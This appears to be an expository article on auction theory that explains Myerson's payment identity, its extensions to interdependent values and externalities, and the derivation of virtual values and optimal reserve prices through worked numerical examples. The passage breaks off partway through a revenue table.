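# Myerson's payment identity and its extension to values and outcomes that depend on other agents

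## The auction problem and the ways other people can matter

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies how to write rules for a group of people when each of them knows something the rule-writer does not. Auctions are the standard example. A seller would like to charge a high price to the buyer who wants the good most, but does not know which buyer that is, and the buyers have good reason not to reveal it. Roger Myerson's *Optimal Auction Design* (1981) identifies the auction that earns such a seller the most. The solution rests on a formula now called the payment identity: if bidders report truthfully, the rule for who gets the good determines what each bidder pays on average, up to a constant. Virtual values, the scores by which the best auction ranks bidders, follow from this identity.

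Later work extended the formula to oil leases, bridges, patents and personal data. In each case, one person's payoff depends on other people in a way that a simple auction leaves out, and the kind of dependence determines how much of the formula still holds.

### One seller, one good, private values

In Myerson's auction problem, a seller with a single object faces n bidders. Each bidder i's private information is a single number, the type θ_i. In the simplest case, θ_i is the most that bidder i would pay for the object. The seller knows only that θ_i is drawn from a distribution F_i with density f_i. The types are independent, and every bidder has the same beliefs about the rivals' types as the seller.

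In this simplest case, values are private, meaning that nothing a bidder could learn from the others would change what the good is worth to that bidder. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2020) gives the example of a charity auction for dinner with a celebrity, where how much you would enjoy the dinner doesn't depend on how much somebody else would. William Vickrey founded auction theory on this case in the early 1960s.

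Suppose the seller simply asks each bidder for a type and then acts on the answers. Two functions describe everything the seller does. The allocation rule x_i(θ) gives the probability that bidder i receives the good when the list of reports is θ = (θ_1, …, θ_n), and the payment rule p_i(θ) gives the amount that bidder i pays. (Myerson's paper has these two letters the other way round.) With honest reports, bidder i's payoff is

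θ_i x_i(θ) − p_i(θ).

This payoff is linear in money. A half chance of the good is worth half as much as the good, and an extra dollar matters as much to a winning bidder as to a losing one. That excludes bidders who dislike risk and bidders who value the good highly but cannot raise the cash.

The running example has two bidders whose types are independent and uniform on 0 to 100, a distribution that Myerson also uses. The higher report always wins, so a bidder with type 60 who reports 60 wins with probability 0.6 if the other bidder is honest. The payment still has to be specified, and three possible rules follow.

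| Payment rule | Type 60 pays if the other type is 40 | Type 60 pays if the other type is 70 | Average payment of type 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner pays the other's report | 40 | 0 | 18 |
| Winner pays half of the winning report | 30 | 0 | 18 |
| Each bidder pays (own report)²/200, win or lose | 18 | 18 | 18 |

Economists judge rules like these at the interim and ex post stages. At the interim stage, a bidder knows only its own type and averages over the types the others might have. At the ex post stage, all the types are known.

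Incentive compatibility requires that no agent gain by misreporting when the others report truthfully. The interim version, with θ_−i for the types of everybody except i, is

E[θ_i x_i(θ_i, θ_−i) − p_i(θ_i, θ_−i)] ≥ E[θ_i x_i(r, θ_−i) − p_i(r, θ_−i)]

for every type θ_i and every false report r, where the average E runs over θ_−i. The ex post version drops the average and demands the inequality for each list of types separately. All three rules in the table pass the interim test. Under any of them the bidder with type 60 expects a payoff of 18 from reporting 60, and 17.5 from reporting either 50 or 70.

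The two payment rules differ ex post, once the bidder learns the other's type. If the winner pays the other's report, as in Vickrey's second-price auction, a truthful bidder has nothing to regret, because its report decides whether it wins but not the price. If the winner pays half of its own report, a bidder who reported 60 and then learned that the other type was 40 would wish it had reported 41 and paid 20.50 instead of 30.

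The participation constraint requires that no agent be worse off taking part than staying out. An agent's outside option is what it gets by staying out. In Myerson's auction this is zero, because a bidder who stays out gets no good and pays nothing. This constraint too has an interim and an ex post form. The last rule in the table satisfies the interim form, since the expected payoff is 18, but violates the ex post form, since a bidder who meets a rival of type 70 pays 18 and gets nothing. Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, in *Optimal and Near-Optimal Mechanism Design with Interdependent Values*, favour the ex post versions partly for this reason. Another reason is that a bidder can then see that honesty is safe without knowing the distribution of the others' types.

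A rule that looks fair can still fail the interim test. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, gives an example with one seller and one buyer. The object is worth either 0 or 80 to the seller and either 20 or 100 to the buyer, each with probability one half. A mediator asks both for their values, recommends a trade whenever the buyer's is higher, and sets the price halfway between. An honest seller with value 0 has an expected profit of 30, because the price is 10 half of the time and 50 the other half. By claiming 80, the same seller trades only with the high-value buyer, but at a price of 90, which raises the expected profit to 45. Myerson's repair changes the terms when the values are 0 and 20 or 80 and 100. The price becomes 20 in the first case and 80 in the second, and the trade goes through only five times in six. The seller then gains nothing by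 lying, but one time in twelve the two sides fail to make a trade that would have benefited at least one of them and hurt neither.

### Why it is enough to study truthful reports

Real sellers seldom ask bidders for their types. They take sealed bids or call out prices, and they could use many other rules. The revelation principle lets us search for the best auction only among mechanisms in which bidders report their types and honesty is an equilibrium, because for any equilibrium of any auction game, one of these mechanisms gives the seller and every bidder the same expected payoffs.

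This is because each bidder in an equilibrium follows a plan that turns a type into a bid, and the seller can offer to carry out that plan for the bidder. The bidder reports a type, the seller works out the bid that this type would have made, and the original rules then apply to the bids. If everyone is honest, the outcome is the same as in the original game. A bidder who lies only makes the seller enter a different bid, which the bidder could have made in the original game but chose not to. As Myerson puts it, a bidder who could gain by lying to the seller could already have gained by "lying to himself".

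The rule under which the winner pays half of the winning report comes from this translation. In a first-price auction, where the highest sealed bid wins and the winner pays it, two bidders with uniform types each bid half of what the good is worth to them. The seller can instead ask for their types directly and do the halving for them.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) traces the first version of the revelation principle to Allan Gibbard in 1973. Several economists then extended it independently, and Myerson gave it its most general form, which also covers hidden actions and mechanisms with several stages. The principle guarantees that honesty is one equilibrium of the new mechanism, but there may be other, worse equilibria. It also assumes that the seller follows the announced rules, even though a seller who learns that a bidder values the item at 60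 would want to charge 59.

### Four ways in which other people matter

In the charity auction, other bidders affect a bidder's payoff only by winning the dinner or raising its price. Jehiel and Moldovanu (2005), in *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms*, distinguish two ways this can fail. Agents may care about the information that others hold, or about what others receive. An oil lease is the usual example of caring about information. With a bridge, a licence or a shared estimate, agents care about what the mechanism does with other people's reports, but these cases differ enough to need separate treatment.

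In the first example, an oil lease, several companies bid for the right to drill in an unexplored area, and each has paid for its own geological tests. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020) uses this example to make the point that a company would probably revise its own estimate if it saw a rival's test results. Such sales are routine. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Advances American Energy Dominance with Third Gulf of America Lease Sale* (2026) reports 69 bids from sixteen companies in August 2026, with high bids totaling $82.7 million for 59 blocks. At least 49 of those blocks therefore drew only one bid, and a company that is the only bidder on a block has some reason to wonder what its rivals' tests showed.

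Economists call values of this kind interdependent. They are easy to confuse with ordinary strategic interest in a rival. Suppose a bidder loves a painting and does not care about resale. Learning a rival's valuation might change her bid, but not how much she wants the painting. If the rival knows whether the painting is an old master or a copy, however, learning the rival's valuation gives her information about the painting itself. Myerson calls the first situation preference uncertainty and the second quality uncertainty, and most real auctions probably contain some of both.

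The lease's value to an oil company depends on the rival's actual test result, not on what the rival reports. If a rival's geologists found nothing and the rival claims a rich field, the claim may change who wins and at what price, but it doesn't change how much oil there is. This weakens the guarantee that a mechanism can give. With private values, if honesty is safe for a bidder ex post, it is safe even when the others lie, because their lies cannot change what the good is worth to that bidder. In the oil lease, an honest company can still lose money if the seller sets its price using a rival's invented survey. Ex post incentive compatibility therefore protects honest bidders here only if the other bidders are honest too.

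Each resident knows exactly what a bridge is worth to him or her, and learning what others know would not change that value. But the residents share the outcome. Either the town builds the bridge and everyone can cross it, or nobody can, so the allocation rule takes the same value for every agent. A neighbour's higher report helps you get the bridge, whereas in an auction it could only make you lose the good, so you are tempted to underreport and rely on your neighbour's report. Suppose the bridge costs 80 and two residents value it at 60 and 40. The town builds if their reports add up to at least the cost, which it then divides in proportion to the reports. If both report honestly, the resident with value 60 pays 48. By reporting 40 instead, that resident still gets the bridge and pays only 40.

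When a seller licenses a cost-saving technology to one of two competing firms, the other firm ends up worse off than if the seller had had nothing to sell, because it now faces a stronger competitor. Say the licence would add 50 to a firm's profit, and a sale to the rival would take 30 away. The firm will pay up to 80 to win if the rival would otherwise get the licence, but only 50 if the seller would otherwise keep it. So the firm's value for the licence is a single number only once we specify what happens when the firm loses.

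Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, had in mind the nuclear arsenal that Ukraine held after the Soviet Union broke up. Neither the United States nor Russia had any direct interest in owning the weapons, but both gave Ukraine large sums or debt relief as it gave them up. In their model, buyers cannot avoid the harm from another buyer getting the object by refusing to take part, so the payoff from staying out is no longer fixed at zero. Many actual sales combine this kind of harm with interdependent values. In the European auctions of third-generation mobile licences, as Jehiel and Moldovanu describe them, a firm's future profit depended on which competitors won licences and on what those competitors privately knew about costs and demand.

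The shared estimate is the newest of the four settings. In *Optimal and Differentially Private Data Acquisition* (Fallah, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022), a platform pools data from many users to estimate a quantity, for example using medical records to identify a treatment. Every user gains when the estimate becomes more accurate. Each also bears a private cost, equal to the privacy they lose multiplied by their sensitivity to losing it. This sensitivity is the user's type. The designer is a buyer here, so it pays the agents.

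This case differs from the oil lease, even though other people's data matter to everyone in it. Users cannot falsify their data, which the platform collects itself or can verify. They can misreport only their privacy sensitivity, and in this model one user's sensitivity carries no information about the quantity the platform wants to estimate. Another user's report matters because it changes how heavily the platform relies on that user's data, which affects the accuracy of an estimate that all participants use. Fallah and colleagues identify this effect, which operates through the estimate's overall error, as the difference between their payment formula and Myerson's.

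In their model, the payoff from staying out is fixed. A user who declines gives up no privacy, receives no payment, and must rely on an estimate from his or her own data alone, whose expected error does not depend on the platform's actions. A firm that boycotts the licence sale has no fixed payoff, because its profit still depends on whether the seller awards the licence to its rival.

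## How truthful reporting fixes what each bidder pays

In the running example, three different payment rules charged a bidder of type 60 the same average amount, 18. Any rule that makes honesty an equilibrium must do the same if the higher type always wins and type 0 pays nothing. This follows from the second lemma in Myerson's 1981 paper, whose proof uses little more than the requirement that no type should want to pass for another.

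### Two types that could imitate each other

Consider one bidder, i, and suppose that the others report honestly. Let X_i(r) be the probability that i wins after reporting r, which is the average of x_i over the others' types, and let P_i(r) be i's average payment. An honest bidder's interim payoff is then U_i(θ_i) = θ_i X_i(θ_i) − P_i(θ_i). Because the types are independent, X_i(r) and P_i(r) depend only on the report, not on the true type of the bidder who makes it. (With correlated types this step fails.)

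Now take two possible types of this bidder, θ and a lower one, θ′. If type θ reports θ′, it gets the same chance of winning as type θ′ at the same average payment, but the good is worth θ − θ′ more to it. Honesty has to pay at least as well:

U_i(θ) ≥ U_i(θ′) + (θ − θ′) X_i(θ′).

Type θ′ must not gain by reporting θ either. It would get the higher type's chance of winning, but the good is worth less to it:

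U_i(θ′) ≥ U_i(θ) − (θ − θ′) X_i(θ).

Adding the two inequalities cancels the payoffs and leaves (θ − θ′)(X_i(θ) − X_i(θ′)) ≥ 0. A higher type must therefore win at least as often as a lower one, which is the monotonicity condition.

Suppose a seller awards the good to the lower report to help the weaker bidder, and type 60 then wins with probability 0.4 and type 80 with probability 0.2. The extra 0.2 is worth 16 to type 80, so a report of 60 must cost at least 16 more than a report of 80, or type 80 will claim to be 60. But the extra 0.2 is worth only 12 to type 60, who would rather claim to be 80 than pay 16 more, so no payment rule can make both types report truthfully.

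The same two inequalities also put limits on how much better off the higher type is:

(θ − θ′) X_i(θ′) ≤ U_i(θ) − U_i(θ′) ≤ (θ − θ′) X_i(θ).

When the higher report wins, type 60 wins with probability 0.6 and type 80 with probability 0.8, so type 80's payoff exceeds type 60's by between 12 and 16. We can narrow this range by comparing each of them with type 70. Type 70 is better off than type 60 by 6 to 7, and type 80 is better off than type 70 by 7 to 8, which makes 13 to 15 in all. Steps of one unit narrow the range to between 13.9 and 14.1. With steps of size δ, the two limits differ by δ times the rise in the winning probability, which is never more than δ. Only one number survives as the steps shrink: the area under X_i between the two types, here 14. Measured from the lowest type a_i, the payoff is

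U_i(θ_i) = U_i(a_i) + ∫ X_i(s) ds, with s running from a_i to θ_i.

The integral is the bidder's information rent, the payoff it keeps because its type is private. A bidder of type 80 could claim to be type 79, so the seller has to leave it slightly more than type 79 gets. The same holds for type 79 relative to type 78, and so on down to the lowest type.

### From payoffs to payments

A payoff is a benefit minus a payment, so the payoff formula gives the payment at once:

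P_i(θ_i) = θ_i X_i(θ_i) − ∫ X_i(s) ds − U_i(a_i).

This is the payment identity. In the running example, X_i(s) = s/100, so type 80 has an expected benefit of 80 × 0.8 = 64 and an information rent of 80²/200 = 32. If type 0 pays nothing, type 80 pays 64 − 32 = 32 on average.

The constant term, U_i(a_i), is the payoff of the lowest type. Since the probability of winning is never negative, U_i cannot fall as the type rises, so if the lowest type is willing to participate, every other type is too. A seller who wants revenue sets this payoff to zero, while one who wants to attract bidders could pay each of them 5 for participating. Neither choice changes a bidder's incentive to report truthfully.

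The argument also runs in reverse. Suppose X_i never falls as the report rises, and the seller charges what the identity prescribes. A bidder of type θ who reports r instead of θ loses

∫ [X_i(s) − X_i(r)] ds, with s running from r to θ.

If r is below θ, the bracket is never negative. If r is above θ, the bracket is never positive, but the integral runs from r down to θ, which reverses the sign. Either way, the bidder gains nothing by lying. In the running example, the loss is (θ − r)²/200, so a bidder of type 80 would lose 2 by reporting 60.

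This converse requires monotonicity. If the seller who awards the good to the lower report uses the same payment formula, the loss from lying becomes −(θ − r)²/200, which is negative, so any lie leaves the bidder better off than the truth.

There is a second way to write the identity, which Brown University's *Myerson's Optimal Auction Design* (2025), a set of lecture notes, uses for deriving virtual values. Instead of subtracting a rent from a benefit, it adds up the price of each increase in the chance of winning:

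P_i(θ_i) = P_i(a_i) + ∫ s dX_i(s).

For each increase in X_i, the bidder pays the size of the increase times the type at which it occurs. The formula also works if X_i is an amount of something. Suppose an advertiser gets 50 clicks by reporting a value of at least $3 per click, and 100 clicks by reporting at least $5. An advertiser who reports $8 pays $3 for each of the first 50 clicks and $5 for each of the next 50, or $400 in total.

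### The lowest report that would have won

The derivation so far is interim. Ex post incentive compatibility gives a stronger result, because every step then holds with the other reports fixed at θ_−i and x_i(·, θ_−i) in place of X_i.

If the seller doesn't use lotteries, x_i is either 0 or 1, and monotonicity means that it can jump only once, from 0 to 1, as the bidder's report rises. It jumps at the critical report, z_i. For a winner of type θ_i, the area under the allocation rule up to θ_i is θ_i − z_i. If a bidder who reports zero pays nothing, the winner therefore pays θ_i − (θ_i − z_i) = z_i, the lowest report that would have won, and a loser pays nothing.

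When there are two bidders and the good goes to the higher report, the critical report is the other bidder's report, which gives the second-price auction. Other allocation rules give other prices. Suppose the seller favours a local firm by adding 10 to its report before comparing it with an outsider's. If the outsider reports 70, the local firm wins with any report above 60 and pays 60. If the local firm reports 40 and the outsider wins, the outsider pays 50. If the winner instead paid the loser's report, bidders would sometimes gain by misreporting. A local firm of type 65 that reported truthfully against an outsider of type 70 would win and pay 70, so it would do better to report less than 60 and lose.

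The ex post identity leaves the seller much less freedom than the interim one because it determines each bidder's payment for every list of reports, not just the average payment. The seller can still choose an amount to add or subtract, which may depend on the other bidders' reports but not on the bidder's own. For example, the seller could refund each bidder a tenth of the rival's report. This would cost the seller money, but no bidder could increase their own refund by lying.

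### The same expected payment in three auctions

We can also use the identity to predict how people bid in auctions where they don't report their types. In *Equilibrium*, a chapter of a textbook manuscript, Hartline (2013) first guesses who wins, uses the identity to compute the expected payment, and then finds the bid that would produce it. The last step is to check that no bidder wants to deviate.

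If the bidder with the higher type wins in the running example, a bidder of type 80 must pay 32 on average. In a first-price auction, this bidder pays only when they win, which happens with probability 0.8, so they must bid 40. In an all-pay auction, where the higher bid wins but both bidders pay their bids, they must bid 32.

| Auction | Bid of type 80 | Probability of paying | Average payment when it pays | Expected payment |
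|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | 80 | 0.8 | 40 | 32 |
| First-price | 40 | 0.8 | 40 | 32 |
| All-pay | 32 | 1 | 32 | 32 |

The same calculation for every type confirms that bidders in the first-price auction bid half their type, and shows that bidders in the all-pay auction bid θ²/200. Both bids rise with the type, so the higher type wins, as guessed. The seller receives an average of 33.3 in each of the three auctions.

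Myerson states the general result as a corollary, the revenue-equivalence theorem. The seller's expected revenue depends only on the allocation rule and the payoffs of the lowest types. Two auctions with the same allocation rule and the same lowest-type payoffs therefore earn the same expected revenue, even if they collect payments differently.

The theorem compares equilibria, and two auctions with sensible-looking rules may not have equilibria in which the same bidders win. Even a single auction can have several equilibria. In the second-price auction, it is also an equilibrium for one bidder always to bid 100 and the other always to bid 0, so that the first always wins and pays nothing. This is consistent with the identity, because a bidder who wins with probability 1 whatever its type has an information rent equal to its whole value.

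Differences between bidders can also break revenue equivalence. One of Hartline's exercises asks whether the higher type can always win a first-price auction when one bidder's type is uniform on 0 to 100 and the other's is uniform on 0 to 50. It cannot. If the higher type always won, the identity would require every type of the strong bidder above 50 to pay 25, and therefore to bid 25. The weak bidder of type 50 would also bid 25 and would win half the time, for an expected payoff of 12.5. But by bidding slightly more than 25, it could win every time and keep almost 25. The first-price auction must therefore sometimes give the good to the bidder who values it less. The second-price auction still gives it to the higher type, so the two auctions allocate the good differently and revenue equivalence does not apply to them.

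The identity fixes how much bidders give up, whether or not anyone receives it. Hartline and Roughgarden, in *Optimal Mechanism Design and Money Burning*, apply it to computer systems that cannot charge money but can make users wait or carry out useless computations. If two users value access to a network at 80 and 40, a second-price rule gives access to the first user, who wastes the equivalent of 40 and has a net value of 40. Choosing a user at random wastes nothing and gives an average net value of 60. The designer cannot keep the second-price allocation and reduce the waste, because honest reporting depends on that waste.

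### Benefits that are not a type times a probability

So far a bidder's benefit has been its type multiplied by its chance of winning. The benefit takes other forms with a bridge or a shared estimate, so we need a more general formula.

Let B_i(r, θ_i) be agent i's expected benefit before payment when its true type is θ_i and it reports r. The agent chooses r to maximise B_i(r, θ_i) − P_i(r), and incentive compatibility means that the best choice is r = θ_i.

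Suppose the agent's type rises slightly. Its payoff changes because its old report now brings a different benefit, and perhaps also because a new report has become better. The second effect is negligible for small changes, since the old report was already the best and the payoff is flat around it. In the running example, a bidder whose type rises from 80 to 81 gains 0.80 if it keeps reporting 80, and truthfully reporting 81 instead adds only 0.005. The envelope argument therefore holds the report constant and uses only the direct effect to find how the payoff changes with the type.

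Let D_i(s) be this direct effect, the derivative of B_i(r, θ) with respect to the true type θ, evaluated where the type and the report both equal s. Adding up the changes from the lowest type gives U_i(θ_i) = U_i(a_i) + ∫ D_i(s) ds, and therefore

P_i(θ_i) = B_i(θ_i, θ_i) − ∫ D_i(s) ds − U_i(a_i).

In words, the payment equals the expected gross benefit, minus the accumulated expected derivative of that benefit with respect to the agent's own type, minus the constant term. For private values, B_i is θ_i X_i(r) and D_i is X_i, which gives back the original identity. (Myerson's original lemma also allows for revision effects, which change a bidder's benefit from winning but not its derivative with respect to the bidder's own type.)

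As a test, suppose a factory's type is a score θ for how well a machine suits it, and the machine is worth θ²/100 to that factory. The higher score wins, and scores are uniform on 0 to 100. A factory with score 80 has an expected benefit of 64 × 0.8 = 51.2. The derivative of the value is 2θ/100, so D_i(s) = (2s/100)(s/100), which integrates to 34.1 from 0 to 80. The expected payment is the difference, about 17.1. A second-price auction gives the same answer, since the factory wins with probability 0.8 and, when it wins, pays its rival's value, which averages 21.3.

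Traditional versions of the envelope argument assumed that people choose from a well-behaved set, such as an interval of quantities. But a mechanism may offer a choice among packages of licences or other options with no natural order. Milgrom and Segal (2002), in *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets*, showed that the set of options needs no such structure. For each outcome, the benefit must vary smoothly enough with the type for the integral of its derivative to recover it, and the derivative must not become too large across the outcomes.

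The converse is harder in this general setting. The payment formula ensures only that the payoff is flat at the honest report, and a flat point can be a minimum, as it was for the seller who favoured the lower report. Sinander (2019), in *The converse envelope theorem*, proves that the envelope formula is equivalent to this flatness condition. He uses the equivalence to extend a classic result, that sellers can implement any increasing allocation rule, to much more general outcomes and preferences, though some form of monotonicity is still necessary.

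Recent work has even carried the identity over to agents with two private numbers. Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Auction Design with ROI-Constrained Bidders*, study advertisers who insist on a minimum return on their spending. An advertiser with value v who demands at least r dollars of value per dollar spent will pay no more than c = v/r for each unit. The payment formula integrates first over types whose cap equals their value, and then over types that share the cap c:

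p(v, c) = v x(v, c) − ∫ x(z, z) dz − ∫ x(z, c) dz,

where z runs from 0 to c in the first integral and from c to v in the second. If an advertiser wins whenever its cap is at least 30, then one with value 80 and cap 50 pays 80 − 20 − 30 = 30. Participation is no longer automatic, however. For some allocation rules the formula produces a payment above the bidder's cap, so the seller has to design the allocation and the payments together.

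### When the payment is unique

With private values and an interval of types, the incentive constraints between neighbouring types determine the payment rule up to a constant. Many textbook proofs instead compute the payment by integrating the report s times the derivative of the allocation rule at s. *Characterization of Incentive Compatible Single-Parameter Mechanisms Revisited* (Apt and Heering, 2022) criticises this approach as incomplete. For example, if a bidder wins exactly when the report is above 50, the derivative is zero everywhere except at 50, where it doesn't exist, so the integral gives a payment of 0 instead of 50.

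This gap is serious because any auction without lotteries has such a jump. Apt and Heering fill it by comparing two payment rules for the same allocation rule and showing that their difference is constant, however many jumps the allocation rule has. Myerson's original squeeze argument doesn't differentiate the allocation rule, so it doesn't have this gap.

Uniqueness fails if there are gaps between types. Suppose a single buyer values a good at either 20 or 100, and the seller wants to sell only to the high-value buyer. Any price between 20 and 100 works, because the high-value buyer is willing to pay it, the low-value buyer gains nothing by accepting, and no types in between narrow the range. With finitely many types, incentive compatibility generally determines only a range of payments, and a seller interested in revenue chooses the highest payment in that range.

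A jump in the benefit can have the same effect even if the types form an unbroken interval. Suppose a machine is worth θ to a firm of type θ below 50 and, because of a subsidy, θ + 30 to a firm of type 50 or above. If the seller serves exactly the firms of type 50 and above, any price from 50 to 80 separates them from the rest. The general formula with a zero constant term gives only the price of 80, because the derivative doesn't include the jump. If the seller instead serves every firm of type 40 and above, the price must be 40, and if it serves only types of 60 and above, the price must be 90. Payments are ambiguous only if the benefit and the allocation jump at the same type.

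*Characterization of Revenue Equivalence* (Heydenreich, Müller and colleagues, 2009) gives an exact condition for payments to be unique up to a constant, which covers all these cases. With the other agents' reports fixed, two reports that lead to the same outcome must cost the same, or the agent would choose the cheaper one. A payment rule therefore amounts to a price for each outcome. For outcomes a and b, let ℓ(a, b) be the smallest amount by which any type assigned b prefers b to a. Then b can cost at most ℓ(a, b) more than a, since otherwise some type assigned b would switch to a. Chaining these limits through other outcomes may give a tighter limit, so let d(a, b) be the tightest. The price of b minus the price of a must lie between −d(b, a) and d(a, b), and both ends of this range are possible. The payments are therefore unique up to a constant if and only if d(a, b) + d(b, a) = 0 for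 every pair of outcomes.

For the buyer who values the good at 20 or 100, the sum is 100 − 20 = 80, the width of the range of prices. For the subsidised machine, it is 80 − 50 = 30. But an example in the 2007 version of the paper shows that uniqueness is possible even with only a few types.

| Type | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c | Assigned outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | a |
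| 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | b |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | c |

Comparing only a and b shows that b must cost between 2 and 3 more than a. The third outcome, c, narrows this to exactly 3. Types 1 and 3 both value c at 1 more than a, and one of them gets a while the other gets c, so c must cost exactly 1 more than a. Type 3 also values b at 2 more than c, so b must cost at least 2 more than c, and therefore at least 3 more than a.

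A designer can often skip this calculation. Heydenreich and colleagues also prove that payments are unique up to a constant for every allocation rule that can be made ex post incentive compatible, provided there are finitely many outcomes, the set of types has no gaps, and the value of each outcome changes continuously with the type. The example of the two-value buyer fails the no-gaps condition, and the example of the subsidised machine fails the continuity condition.

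### Where the formula and its name come from

Revenue equivalence is older than the identity. In 1961, Vickrey found that in symmetric cases a Dutch auction, in which the price falls until somebody accepts it, earns the same average revenue as a progressive auction, in which the price rises until only one bidder remains. Myerson presents this result as a special case of his 1981 theorem, and also credits John Riley and William Samuelson with independent work on optimal auctions.

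Myerson doesn't name the payment formula, and economists have usually presented it under the name of its consequence. For example, Krishna (2009) states it in *Auction Theory* under the heading "Revenue Equivalence". Others call it Myerson's Lemma, a name that Apt and Heering trace to a 2004 book by Paul Milgrom.

The term "payment identity" seems to come from computer science. Hartline and Roughgarden already used it in a May 2008 conference paper, citing Myerson for the result, and Hartline also uses it in his textbook manuscript, *Mechanism Design and Approximation*. By 2025 Myerson's name had become attached to the term. *Truthful, Credible, and Optimal Auctions for Matroids via Blockchains and Commitments* (2025) has a section called "Myerson's Payment Identity", which gives the version for auctions without lotteries, where each winner pays the critical report.

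## From the payment identity to virtual values and the optimal auction

The payment identity gives each type's payment separately. A seller choosing an auction cares about revenue averaged over all the types a bidder might have, and so must trade off revenue from one type against revenue from another. For a lone buyer, the best price is 20 if the buyer values the good at 20, and 70 if the buyer values it at 70. No single price is best in both cases, because any price that type 20 would accept leaves type 70 a rent of at least 50.

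The virtual value solves this problem by subtracting from each type's value the revenue that the seller loses on higher types by serving it. Hartline (2013), in *Optimal Mechanisms*, compares this to amortized analysis, a computer science method that spreads computational work over the steps that cause it. Myerson proves the identity and, in the next lemma, substitutes it into the seller's revenue. This substitution yields the virtual values and introduces only one new term, the density f_i.

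### Averaging the payment over types

Let b_i be bidder i's highest possible type. Averaging the payment identity over the bidder's types gives

E[P_i(θ_i)] = ∫ t X_i(t) f_i(t) dt − ∫ [∫ X_i(s) ds] f_i(t) dt − U_i(a_i),

where t runs from a_i to b_i and s runs from a_i to t.

The double integral is the average information rent. For each type t, it adds up the winning probabilities of all the types s below t. We can add up the same quantities in the other order, by fixing s and asking which types collect X_i(s) as part of their rent. The answer is every type above s, and the bidder has such a type with probability 1 − F_i(s). The average rent is therefore

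∫ X_i(s) (1 − F_i(s)) ds, with s running from a_i to b_i.

In the running example, type t has a rent of t²/200, which averages 16.7 across types. Reversing the order of integration gives the same average, since the integral of (s/100)(1 − s/100) from 0 to 100 is also 16.7.

Multiplying and dividing by f_i(s) puts the rent in the same form as the benefit, so that the two combine:

E[P_i(θ_i)] = ∫ [s − (1 − F_i(s))/f_i(s)] X_i(s) f_i(s) ds − U_i(a_i).

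The expression in square brackets is the virtual value of type s, written φ_i(s). Summing over the bidders gives

expected revenue = E[Σ φ_i(θ_i) x_i(θ)] − Σ U_i(a_i).

Since at most one bidder gets the good, expected revenue equals the winner's expected virtual value minus the constant terms. The virtual value is counted as zero if the seller keeps the good. This formula holds for every incentive-compatible auction, including suboptimal ones.

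For types uniform on 0 to 100, the virtual value is θ − (100 − θ) = 2θ − 100. The higher of two such types averages 66.7, so the winner's virtual value averages 33.3, which is the revenue of the three auctions compared earlier.

A bidder's payment equals its virtual value times its probability of winning only on average across types. Type 80 has a virtual value of 60 and wins with probability 0.8, so the product is 48, but it pays 32. Type 30 has a virtual value of −40 and wins with probability 0.3, so the product is −12, but it pays 4.5. The seller can use virtual values to decide who should get the good, but still needs the payment identity to work out what each bidder pays.

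### Rent to higher types, or marginal revenue

The fraction (1 − F_i)/f_i is the probability of a type higher than bidder i's, divided by the density at bidder i's type. Suppose the seller posts a price to a single bidder whose type is uniform on [0, 100], and cuts it from 60 to 59. Types between 59 and 60, which occur with probability 0.01, now buy at 59 and add 0.59 to expected revenue. Types above 60 would have bought anyway and now pay 1 less, which lowers expected revenue by 0.40. The net gain is 0.19 for an extra 0.01 of sale probability, or 19 per unit of probability, which is the virtual value of type 59.5.

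The same calculation for a cut from 40 to 39 gives a revenue change of −0.21, or −21 per unit. A buyer of type 39.5 would pay 39, but the seller is better off without that sale because every higher type would also pay the lower price. Type 100 has a virtual value of 100 because there are no higher types. Type 0 has a virtual value of −100, since it pays nothing and serving it lowers the price for every other type.

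Bulow and Roberts (1989), in *The Simple Economics of Optimal Auctions*, recognised this as a calculation from introductory economics. Imagine that the bidder is a whole market of consumers whose values follow the distribution F_i. At price p, a monopolist sells the quantity q = 1 − F_i(p) and earns R = pq. Differentiating with respect to quantity gives

dR/dq = p − (1 − F_i(p))/f_i(p).

The virtual value of a type is therefore the marginal revenue from selling to one more consumer of that type. Bulow and Roberts show that the auction problem is almost identical to that of a monopolist who charges different prices in different markets and has a limited stock. Each bidder corresponds to a market. The monopolist sends each unit to the market where marginal revenue is highest, and stops selling when marginal revenue falls below cost.

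Quint (2023), in *Recurring Themes in Auction Theory and Mechanism Design*, points out that a bidder's virtual value averages a_i, the lowest possible type. The average must equal a_i because a seller who gives a bidder the good regardless of its report can charge only what the lowest type would pay.

### The best auction when virtual values rise

Once revenue is in this form, the seller can set the constant terms to zero and choose the winner separately for each list of types. The seller does best by giving the good to the bidder with the highest virtual value if that value is above zero, and keeping the good otherwise.

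This rule ignores incentives, and it works only if it is monotone. Regularity, the condition that φ_i rises with the type, guarantees monotonicity. Myerson requires a strict rise, while later authors usually also allow flat stretches. Honest reporting is then optimal if each winner pays its critical report, by the converse of the payment identity.

A distribution is regular exactly when its revenue curve is concave, meaning that each extra unit of sale probability adds less revenue than the one before. *Randomly Wrong Signals* (Lobel, Moreira and Mouchtaki, 2025) lists the uniform, exponential and normal distributions as regular, along with every other distribution whose density has a concave logarithm.

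In the running example, both bidders have the virtual value 2θ − 100, so the bidder with the higher type also has the higher virtual value, and a bidder's virtual value is positive when their type is above 50. The optimal auction is therefore a second-price auction with a reserve price of 50. The seller refuses to sell for less than 50, and the winner pays the larger of 50 and the other bidder's report.

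With one bidder, this is a posted price of 50. The bidder accepts half the time, so the seller earns 25. With two bidders, both types are below 50 a quarter of the time, and the seller earns nothing. Half the time exactly one type is above 50, and the price is 50. In the remaining quarter both are above 50, and the price is the lower type, which averages 66.7. Expected revenue is 25 + 16.7 = 41.7, compared with 33.3 without a reserve.

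The reserve helps when only one bidder's value is above 50, since it raises the average price from 25 to 50. This happens half the time, so it raises expected revenue by 12.5. The reserve hurts when both values are below 50, because the seller forgoes a sale at an average price of 16.7. This happens a quarter of the time, so it lowers expected revenue by 4.2.

| Number of bidders | Revenue without a reserve | Revenue with a reserve of 50 |
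|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 25 |
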